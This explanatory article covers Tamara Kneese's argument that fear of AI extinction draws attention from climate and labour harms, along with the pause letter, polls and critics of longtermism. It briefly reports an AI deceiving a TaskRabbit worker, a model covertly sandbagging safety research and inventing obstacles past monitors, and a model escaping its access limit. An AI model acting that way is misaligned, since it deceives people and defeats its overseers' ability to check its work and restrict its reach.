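# Tamara Kneese's critique of existential-risk framings of AI

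## Tamara Kneese and the 2023 dispute over AI extinction risk

Tamara Kneese is a media scholar and labor organizer who studies how computing harms workers and the environment. In *Climate Justice & Labor Rights*, Kneese (2023) argued that fear of AI wiping out humanity draws attention and money away from climate change. She also holds that AI's real existential threat is its effect on the climate. That wording comes from an announcement by Data & Society, then her employer, summarizing an article by Kneese and her colleague Meg Young. ADM+S (2025), an Australian research center on automated decision-making, republished the announcement.

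Kneese was writing in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The idea that AI might cause human extinction had moved from specialist forums to newspaper front pages, and researchers who had spent years studying AI's existing harms were objecting loudly.

### Kneese's career

Kneese earned her doctorate in media, culture and communication at New York University and then taught media studies at the University of San Francisco, where she also directed the program in gender and sexualities studies. She left to join the chipmaker Intel as director of developer engagement on its green software team. Green software is code written or scheduled to cause fewer emissions, for instance by training a model when the local grid has plenty of renewable power. She then became lead researcher at the Green Software Foundation and wrote its first *State of Green Software* report.

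On July 12, 2023, Data & Society (2023), a New York nonprofit that studies the social effects of data and automation, announced that Kneese had joined to direct its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab. The lab develops ways for communities to help assess how automated systems affect them. In January 2025 she took charge of Data & Society's new program on climate, technology and justice. Its first projects were a study of AI's environmental and social effects, including how data centers affect the human rights of nearby communities, and a history and ethnography of resistance inside the tech industry. In her spare time, she organizes with the Tech Workers Coalition, a labor group.

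She still ran the climate program in December 2025, when Data & Society (2025) hosted a conversation between her and Eliza Pan of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. By May 2026 she had become a senior research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with academic and civil-society groups. (Her Data & Society profile, *Tamara Kneese*, mistakenly calls it the "Partnership for AI".) The UVA Environmental Institute announced that she would start a one-year fellowship at the University of Virginia in September 2026 and collect cases of how towns have bargained with tech companies over data centers.

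Kneese makes her complaint about misdirected attention as someone who has worked on emissions inside the industry. In her 2023 report, she wrote that carbon accounting in the industry tends to take precedence over other kinds of action.

### The terms of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A machine that escaped human control and took over the world would be an example, but a war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would not. Kneese calls climate change an existential threat without defining the phrase. It matters a good deal whether she means it in this strict sense or in the everyday sense of a danger to lives and homes on a vast scale.

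Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in what we do now. A longtermist with a million dollars to give might spend it on slightly lowering the chance of human extinction rather than on treating people who are sick today, because extinction would also prevent the births of all future people. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Effective altruists often compare charities by how many lives each saves per dollar.

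Effective altruists do pay attention to climate change. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a post on the movement's online forum, describes a Cambridge summer fellowship that divided its fellows among AI, climate change, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and a miscellaneous group. The writer, one of those fellows, was uneasy about treating the dangers as nearly independent, an approach that encourages people to ask which is the biggest. Kneese's view doesn't fit this division either, since she sees AI as part of the climate problem.

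Techno-solutionism is the habit of treating social and political problems as ones a technical product can fix. Kneese's report gives carbon offsets as an example. A company keeps emitting and pays for a project elsewhere that promises to absorb or prevent an equal amount of emissions. She wrote that only 4 percent of offsets remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Safety researchers worry, for example, about a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. AI ethics is research and advocacy centered on harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, exploitation and pollution. One example is *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, in which Williams, Miceli and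 Gebru argue that organizing workers across borders should be at the center of the fight for ethical AI.

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes how Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing expert who took leave to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, had thought until a few months earlier that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He then discovered that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks this is exaggerated, but less than he would like.

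### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. During the pause, the labs would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, while policymakers worked on new regulators, liability rules and watermarks for AI-generated media.

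The institute called for a pause because it believed labs were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It did not think "unelected tech leaders" should decide whether to take that risk for everyone. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on March 31, the institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match people at almost any task, but it saw no natural law against it. It also argued that labs would not slow down on their own, since each might welcome a pause but still fear losing ground to the others, so a pause had to cover all of them. Biologists had set a precedent by halting some recombinant DNA experiments over safety fears, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, let scientists and officials agree on rules for the research.

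Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, both signed the letter. Mila announced Bengio's signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The Future of Life Institute had drafted the text in consultation with Bengio and others. To support its opening claim about profound risks, the letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

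All four objected to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they attributed the harm to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. They liked some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking. But in a passage that appears in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and turned the discussion to imagined digital minds with human-competitive intelligence. Their point about who deploys the systems, and on whom, still holds, although the word "imagined" is now out of date.

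They also called the institute a longtermist organization, sympathetic to a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people (quoted in Axbom, 2023). In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said more bluntly, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The report also identified Musk's foundation as a major donor to the institute.

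The charge was partly fair. The letter raises propaganda and the automation of jobs, which were near-term concerns in 2023, but it does not mention discrimination, the people who label data or energy use. In the FAQs, the institute did list discrimination, the concentration of economic power and environmental degradation among harms that deserve work, and argued that nobody has to choose between these and the larger dangers.

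The two sides were also closer on policy than their tone suggests. The institute wanted labs to step back from a race to ever-larger models. Fortune (2023) reported that Bender reminded people that she and her co-authors had criticized the rush to larger language models in 2020. The two sides disagreed about why labs should slow down, and Mitchell suspected that the institute's account of the reasons mainly served its own supporters.

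### The extinction statement

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist whom the press calls a godfather of AI.

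A one-sentence statement has no room for argument, but Häggström gives a fair outline of the reasons behind it. He argues that people can build machines that far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take over the world, and may do so before long. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude local search, and it would be bizarre if it had found the best possible design. Unless developers take great care, such a machine could end up with goals unlike ours. Almost any goal would give it reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal, and humans might be in the way. Häggström admits that nearly every step is uncertain, but he thinks it reckless to treat this uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing. Hinton, whom he quotes, considered this danger more serious than bias and discrimination, but said that those were already happening and needed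 urgent attention.

The reply closest to Kneese's, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), appeared on the site fast.ai a day after the statement. It argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. The world was still in a pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change, which the signatories had not mentioned, had very likely begun. The essay also warns that the regulation AI executives were proposing would cement their power. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds the practical objection that forecasts in such a fast-moving field become less useful for planning the further ahead they reach.

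Burrell (2023), the director of research at Data & Society, made a harsher case a month before Kneese arrived there. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, she argued that a disaster that is always about to happen creates urgency and can never be disproved. She found it suspicious that Altman had signed the statement on extinction risk soon after suggesting that European rules on copyright, privacy and policing might drive OpenAI out of Europe. Her point about disproof is weaker than it looks, because she also cites Hinton's old prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete as one that events had contradicted, so forecasts about AI can be disproved. Her suspicion about motive fits Altman better than Hinton, an emeritus professor who had just resigned from Google, and neither man's motives would show whether the danger is real.

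Bill McKibben, one of the best-known climate campaigners in the United States, also signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, was pleased to see his name. His signature shows that one person can worry about both AI and the climate, but it is little evidence of how funding and press coverage are divided between them.

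### The quarrel over attention

The ethics researchers were most concerned about money and headlines. Häggström quotes a complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". This distraction argument holds that attention to AI extinction risk reduces attention to harms happening now. It depends on the supply of attention being more or less fixed. If alarm about extinction makes people more curious about everything AI does, the older concerns could gain from it, and Häggström treats this as an empirical question that nobody had settled by 2024. He had expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

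Some people wanted attention paid to both present harms and future risks. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden White House that February, shared a new statement on AI harms that Gebru had also signed. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, she cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". The Future of Life Institute moved partly in that direction in February 2024, when it joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in an open letter about existential threats that named the climate crisis along with pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI.

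Warnings about extinction have since become more specific. In September 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people building advanced AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put his own estimate above 10 percent. People used to label the two camps "near-term" and "long-term". In 2024, Häggström had already proposed dropping those labels because many experts expected the decisive breakthrough within a few years. A warning about 2030 makes the labels even less apt, and makes it harder to dismiss extinction risk as a concern only for people who care about the distant future.

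### What Kneese has written about extinction

Kneese came to this argument late and has never made it her main subject. Her direct statements are limited to a 2024 talk, some essays, her 2023 book about death online (*Death Glitch*), and a short passage in the report that the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published in two parts on August 2 and 3, 2023.

Most of Kneese's work concerns climate, labor and what happens to people's digital lives after they die. For example, Kneese and Strubell (2025), in *A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI's Impacts*, asked for clear standards for estimating how much energy data centers really need. She belongs to the Capacitor Collective, whose *Notes Toward a Digital Workers' Inquiry* appeared in 2025, and Places Journal's *Tamara Kneese* lists *The New Death* (2022), a collection on mortality and death care that she co-edited.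 She mentions extinction by AI in passing. In the 2023 passage, she contrasts it with climate change and does not argue that it could never happen.

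## August 2023: does fear of AI draw attention from climate change and labor?

Most of Part I of Kneese's 2023 report is about how companies build AI. Her remarks on extinction fill one paragraph near the end and make more sense after reading the preceding pages.

Kneese points out that generative AI, which appears to run by itself, relies on data workers, often poorly paid, who label data and moderate content. Other workers mine cobalt in the Democratic Republic of Congo, assemble hardware in Foxconn's Chinese factories or handle electronic waste in India. She thinks the complexity of this supply chain helps to hide it, even from engineers. She cites research by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, who found that this complexity can cloud developers' sense of agency and, with it, their sense of responsibility.

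Tech companies tend to respond to environmental concerns about AI by measuring emissions. Kneese, who had worked on green software at Intel, sees some use in that. Hugging Face's language model BLOOM had a smaller carbon footprint than OpenAI's GPT-3, partly because its makers trained it on cleaner electricity. But a developer on a deadline may have no say over where or when a model trains, and managers may care more about cost, performance and shipping quickly. Carbon is also only one of the environmental impacts. The researcher Shaolei Ren pointed out that the best hours for limiting carbon emissions can be bad ones for water use. A life-cycle assessment, which counts a technology's impacts from mining and manufacture through use to disposal, would cover more of them. Kneese still doubts that better data changes much unless somebody has the power to act on it, and she notes that most companies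 were missing their net-zero targets.

### The passage on extinction

Kneese makes two complaints in the paragraph on extinction. The first is that companies were producing energy-intensive chatbots when the world badly needed climate action, and she calls generative AI a distraction from "the very real existential threat of climate change". The second is that the concerns of people who warn about AI "eclipse attention that should go to climate matters". It's possible to accept the first complaint and reject the second. If the labs had complied with the pause letter of March 2023, it would have slowed the race to larger models that she objects to.

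Kneese's example of a warning is Geoffrey Hinton's remark that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023) quotes Hinton as saying on May 5 that he wouldn't like to "devalue climate change", which he called "a huge risk too". He thought AI might be more urgent because people already know that if they stop burning carbon, "eventually things will be okay". For AI, he said, it was "not at all clear what you should do". He dismissed a pause as "utterly unrealistic" and wanted "a lot of resources" devoted to finding an answer.

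Kneese reports Hinton as saying that climate change is the easier problem to solve, but he made the slightly weaker claim that it is easy to recommend a remedy. Getting companies and governments to adopt the remedy is much harder, as the missed net-zero targets suggest.

The fact that climate change has a known remedy can also be used to argue for putting either climate or AI first. If burning less carbon is certain to work, an hour a regulator spends on it will probably do some good, but an extra hour of research on keeping control of advanced AI might be worth more if nobody knows how to do it.

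Hinton did want more money for AI safety. Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, quotes a tweet in which Hinton said that people should keep developing AI but "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe". He was comparing safety spending with spending on AI development, and he did not propose taking anything from climate work. This is consistent with Kneese's wording, since she says that such arguments "can be used" to steer money, press coverage and regulators toward AI, though she gives no example of anyone using them that way.

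### The argument in premises

Spelled out, her argument needs three premises:

1. Attention, money and regulators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them that climate and labor would otherwise get.
3. The harms to climate and labor are more certain, or more pressing, than extinction by AI.

Kneese supports the third premise best, at least for the climate. She cites the 2023 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, to argue that the gap between pledges and actual cuts makes warming above 1.5 degrees Celsius highly likely this century, and that the effects are already catastrophic. This shows that the harm is real and under way, but not that it outweighs extinction by AI, because a less likely harm can still deserve more effort if it is much worse. Kneese doesn't estimate the risk from AI, which she would need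 to do to rank the two.

She assumes the other two premises. The first is plausible enough, although a new worry can sometimes bring in new money. Her argument depends mostly on the second, and a quotation from Hinton can't establish it, because it shows how one scientist ranked two dangers but not whether anyone moved money or reporters as a result. Adding labor also stretches her text, since the sentence about eclipsed attention mentions only the climate, and labor comes in from the rest of the report.

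### Has extinction talk crowded out other concerns?

Most of the evidence concerns the usual form of the distraction argument, which is about AI's present harms rather than the climate. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct that argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. In their version, extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy debates while they lobby for self-regulation, helps companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

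They find little support for any of the four. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. Executives also dominated policy debates in tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. As for politicians, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite search trends and funding figures suggesting that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread.

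Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but allow that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might fund the cleaning of training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. However, steady or rising interest in AI ethics doesn't rule out distraction, because interest might have risen faster without the competition. Uuk, a co-author, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter and is on one side of the dispute. The four effects don't bear directly on climate policy.

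Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not skew the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

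The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly did not fall. In the first study, the same headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The result most favorable to the distraction argument came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

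These experiments are good, but their question is narrow. Reading five headlines in one sitting is a weak substitute for three years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important they found other societal issues, the measure closest to Kneese's claim about the climate, but they report no result for it in the main text of their article.

Warnings of extinction may not draw much public attention in the first place. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that such warnings have failed to produce sustained mobilization. They say people prefer not to think about death, can't see themselves in the story, and worry more about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems.

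### What Americans worried about in 2026

American polls from 2026 suggest that fear of extinction has not drawn attention from AI's effects on the environment. If it had, people should have lost interest in data centers as alarm about AI grew. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 10,548 adults taken in July and August, in which 54 percent said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January. The share who thought them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 percent, and for local jobs from 15 to 24 percent.

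Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May, found that 71 percent opposed building an AI data center locally, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant. Forty-six percent worried a great deal about the data centers' environmental impact. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition was still growing that summer, rising from 49 to 61 percent in four months.

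Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73 percent of respondents were also concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

The two worries also seem to be growing in the same part of the population. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed. In the Gallup survey, 56 percent of Democrats strongly opposed local data centers, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. Liberals and Democrats are not the same group, and separate polls can't show that the same people hold both views. But these figures give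 little sign that concern about one has displaced concern about the other.

They are weaker evidence about climate change itself. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the resources that data centers use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Others talked about pollution, noise, traffic or higher bills. Someone can fight a data center over the water supply without thinking much about global warming, which Kneese feared people would neglect.

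### Sanders and the data centers

Senator Bernie Sanders is a good test of the distraction argument because critics accused him of making the switch it predicts. In April 2026 he hosted a panel on AI's existential threat, with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute among the speakers. Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized the panel on May 4 in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast. Hanna granted that Sanders brought up data centers and labor but complained that he "focuses primarily on the doomerism". Maréchal, a policy researcher, couldn't understand why a lifelong ally of labor had turned to existential risk. She thought he had been "really on point" at a press conference with union leaders a few weeks before, apart from a few lines about doom.

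His bills give a more mixed picture. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a moratorium on new AI data centers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with warnings from industry leaders and scientists, many of them about jobs, and includes Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". It also quotes the pause letter at length. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws on several matters:

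- The government would review AI products before release, to protect working families, civil rights and "the future of humanity".
- Policies would prevent job losses from AI, and companies would share their wealth with the public.
- New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change, and would have to create union jobs.
- Affected communities could reject a data center.

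Sanders used the fear of extinction here as one argument for a bill with many labor and climate conditions. He was still leading the Senate version when Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill on June 24, seven weeks after the podcast, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The critics were right that Sanders was spending more time on extinction. The magazine *Reason* reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a separate bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. He had not dropped his earlier causes, at least on paper. Neither bill is law, and the Associated Press reported in March that the moratorium was unlikely to advance in either chamber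 (KIRO 7, 2026).

### Money and regulators' time

Surveys can't settle whether Kneese is right about money and regulation, because respondents don't control either. A foundation can move a grant from clean energy to AI safety without any change in public opinion. A committee chair with time for one more hearing has to choose a subject, even if the public cares about all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI that seems human, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether fear of AI diverts funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

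Talk of extinction seems to have reached people with power. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023, and that the Center for AI Safety helped draft the California bill that Newsom vetoed. On the podcast, Maréchal said effective altruists were pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Bender complained that one of Senator Chuck Schumer's nine AI forums had been entirely about existential risk, though one forum in nine is weak evidence that the topic crowded out others.

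None of this shows whether climate or labor lost anything. A donor who pays for AI safety fellowships might otherwise have given the money to malaria nets or spent it on themselves. Testing this properly would mean tracking the same funders, committees and newsrooms from before 2023 to see whether their climate and labor work shrank as their AI work grew, compared with similar bodies that ignored the extinction debate. Without a comparison like that, Kneese's second premise remains a reasonable suspicion about institutions.

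### How speculative is the risk?

Critics, including Hoes and Gilardi, often call extinction risk "speculative", but the word fits some parts of the argument better than others. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16 percent on matched tasks framed as capabilities work. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model got past a limit on its access and gained limited internet access. Neither model tried to take over anything, and OpenAI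 linked the poor work to GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts about the tasks, many of which it should arguably have refused openly. These findings make loss of control a present engineering problem, but human extinction is still an inference about more capable systems.

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many that defined AI by comparing it with humans, treated machine consciousness as a matter of time, or gave percentages for events whose probability nobody knows how to calculate. Hardly any discussed the chips, investment, politics and server farms that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues think such papers lend weight to fears that policymakers should not put first. They want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how AI is embedded in society, including who owns the infrastructure, because any AI future has to develop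 from those conditions. They also hold that attention is limited, so time spent on one future leaves less for other futures or present problems.

This is close to Kneese's view, and the complaint about missing infrastructure is a good one. But a risk isn't small just because many papers about it are weak, and the authors searched for those papers in September 2024, two years before OpenAI's findings. Their remedy may also compete with AI safety less than they suppose. To stop a dangerous training run, a government would have to know who finances the data centers and where their electricity comes from. The quarterly reports in Sanders's moratorium bill would cover each center's financing, energy use and agreements with utilities, along with emissions, water and wages.

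## 2023 to 2024: longtermism, digital immortality and other critics of AI safety

Before writing about extinction, Kneese wrote *Death Glitch* (2023), a study of what happens to people's profiles, files and devices after they die. Her criticism of longtermism extends the book's argument about the failures of techno-solutionism.

### The upkeep of the digital dead

Kneese disputes tech companies' suggestion that data lasts forever. She argues that products and companies fail, sometimes before their customers die, and that other people then have to look after what is left. In *Making Kin with Chatbots at the End of the World*, a talk she gave in April 2024, she said that someone always has to do the hard work of maintaining automated systems, and that it often falls to women and to marginalized groups in the Global South.

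Suppose a woman leaves her children a smart home and twenty years of photographs stored online. Her children have to find her passwords, pay for storage, convert files in obsolete formats and keep the collection searchable, usually without clear rules. They also depend on strangers who run the servers and label the data.

Generative AI adds to this work, a point Kneese made in an August 2023 *Wired* op-ed, *Using Generative AI to Resurrect the Dead Will Create a Burden for the Living*. A chatbot uses chips and electricity every time a mourner talks to it, while an old profile can sit on a server. Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, expect that within our lifetimes people may commonly leave behind AI agents that can say new things on their behalf. Wakefield (2025), in *Talk to your dead grandmother thanks to AI*, described an advertisement for 2wai, an app that builds a replica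 of a relative from a three-minute filmed interview.

### Amazon's dead grandmother

Kneese has at least twice used the example of an Alexa demonstration at a Las Vegas conference in June 2022. Rohit Prasad, the head scientist for Amazon's voice assistant, spoke of the many people who had died in the pandemic, then played a video in which a child asks for Grandma to finish reading him *The Wizard of Oz* and the speaker reads on in his dead grandmother's voice. According to *Amazon's plan for Alexa to mimic anyone's voice raises fears* (Mellor, 2022), Alexa would need less than a minute of recorded audio to copy a voice. *Amazon's Alexa could soon speak in a dead relative's voice* (Allyn, 2022) quotes Prasad as saying that AI can't eliminate the pain of loss but "can definitely make their memories last".

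Prasad described the task as voice conversion rather than speech generation. Alexa read the text of a book in the grandmother's voice and did not make up anything for her to say. Kneese accepted the distinction but thought Amazon was still offering the voice as a good enough substitute for the woman.

She also opened an essay in *The Baffler* with this scene. In the opening paragraphs, which Longreads reprinted, she calls talking with dead relatives a fantasy that "barely covers for Amazon's real goal", which she takes to be harnessing and selling data from people's homes. The essay appears to be "Memento Mori: Making kin with AI at the end of the world", which OverDrive's *The Baffler no. 72* (2024) lists in the January 2024 issue.

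She gives some evidence for the charge in her talk. She said Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would use people's conversations with Alexa to train the language model behind it. So Amazon did want the data, but training a model on recordings is different from selling them, and the announcement doesn't show that Amazon designed the grandmother feature to get them.

Kneese uses the example of the futurist Ray Kurzweil to show what a family can lose when a company controls a chatbot of a dead relative. Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, had saved his father's letters and photographs in a storage unit for decades and used them to train a chatbot. His daughter Amy, a cartoonist, could talk to this version of her grandfather, who had died before she was born, but she was not allowed to keep a record of its answers. Amy's partner explained that the family might own the source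 material but not what a tech company's algorithm made from it.

### What Kneese told the transhumanists

Kneese gave the April 2024 talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists aim to extend human life and abilities through technology, in some versions by becoming digital. She had met members of the association in Provo, Utah, in 2019 while researching her book, and she spoke of them warmly. She said some transhumanists are deeply individualistic, but this group seemed to her more collective and more interested in ancestors and caring for kin.

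After describing the energy and water that data centers use, Kneese said, "The true existential risk of AI is its association with climate change." She added that the risk also lay in directing resources in ways that do not help people and the planet flourish. She then discussed "long-termist fantasies" of becoming digital to escape the planet.

In the talk, she named no longtermist philosopher and discussed no longtermist argument. Her examples were Amazon, Kurzweil and Blake Lemoine, an engineer who lost his job at Google after announcing that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine later joined a startup that builds chatbot versions of people for social media, and he has suggested that the chatbots could also talk to a person's family after that person dies. These examples illustrate transhumanist hopes, and companies selling them, much better than they illustrate longtermism. In September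 2024 she discussed a similar subject on the podcast episode *What Happens to Our Digital Footprints When We Die?*, where Marx (2024) asked her why some tech billionaires were so keen to become chatbots.

Kneese seems to link the two groups because both promise a distant future, such as an everlasting digital grandmother or digital people in space, but say little about the chips, electricity, water and workers needed to reach it. Both also treat a limit of human life, such as death or a damaged planet, as something a product can remove, which is why she sees techno-solutionism in each.

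Kneese's complaint about plans for digital immortality is fair, because servers need a physical site and the people who hope to live on them will need a working power grid for a very long time. She wasn't simply telling her audience to give up, since she asked them how to build systems with that long-term maintenance in mind.

She also saw one benefit in the excitement about generative AI, because it had finally got people discussing the environmental effects of the whole computing industry. This is slightly at odds with her complaint the previous August that warnings about AI overshadowed climate change, although that complaint was about fear of AI rather than excitement about it.

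### Longtermism without digital people

An October 2022 op-ed in the Los Angeles Times connected longtermism with becoming digital before Kneese did. It claimed that longtermism's architects cared less about ecosystems than about reaching what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "technological maturity", which the op-ed described as the moment when people turn into bits. Some longtermists do hope for enormous numbers of digital people. *Strategies for Colonizing Death* (2025), an article in the journal *Religions*, links digital immortality to transhumanist hopes for long life and treats both as a denial of death.

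But longtermism is an ethical view, and transhumanism is a goal for technology. A longtermist could want future people to live ordinary lives on a healthy Earth, and a transhumanist could want to live to 300 without caring about anyone born after that. A person can fear extinction by AI without being either, since many who fear it expect the danger within their own lifetimes.

Kneese also cares about future generations. In the talk, she asked what the growth of computing would look like in the long term and whether it was "a sustainable investment in our collective future". She objects to a particular picture of the future and to who would bear its burdens.

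### The TESCREAL dispute

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru group these movements under their acronym TESCREAL, which covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want people or their successors to settle space, singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and rationalists are a community that tries to reason better. In *TESCREALism*, Torres and Sirius (2023) discuss the seven movements as a single "bundle".

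Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, for instance, popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres think the eugenicists' ranking of people by intelligence survives in the race to build superintelligent machines. This history may help explain whose interests the movements overlook, but it isn't evidence of whether advanced AI is dangerous.

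The writer Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine *Asterisk* with *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan grants that the label captures some assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan argues that people who hold one of the seven views don't necessarily hold the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres and Gebru apply the label to both Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying it will cost lives.

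Kneese's argument about upkeep applies far better to Andreessen than to Yudkowsky. Andreessen's plans need many data centers, while the indefinite pause Yudkowsky calls for would presumably need fewer. Kneese avoids part of the mistake by distinguishing between kinds of transhumanist. Her phrase "long-termist fantasies that involve becoming digital" might also refer only to longtermists who have such fantasies, but she doesn't mention any other kind of longtermist.

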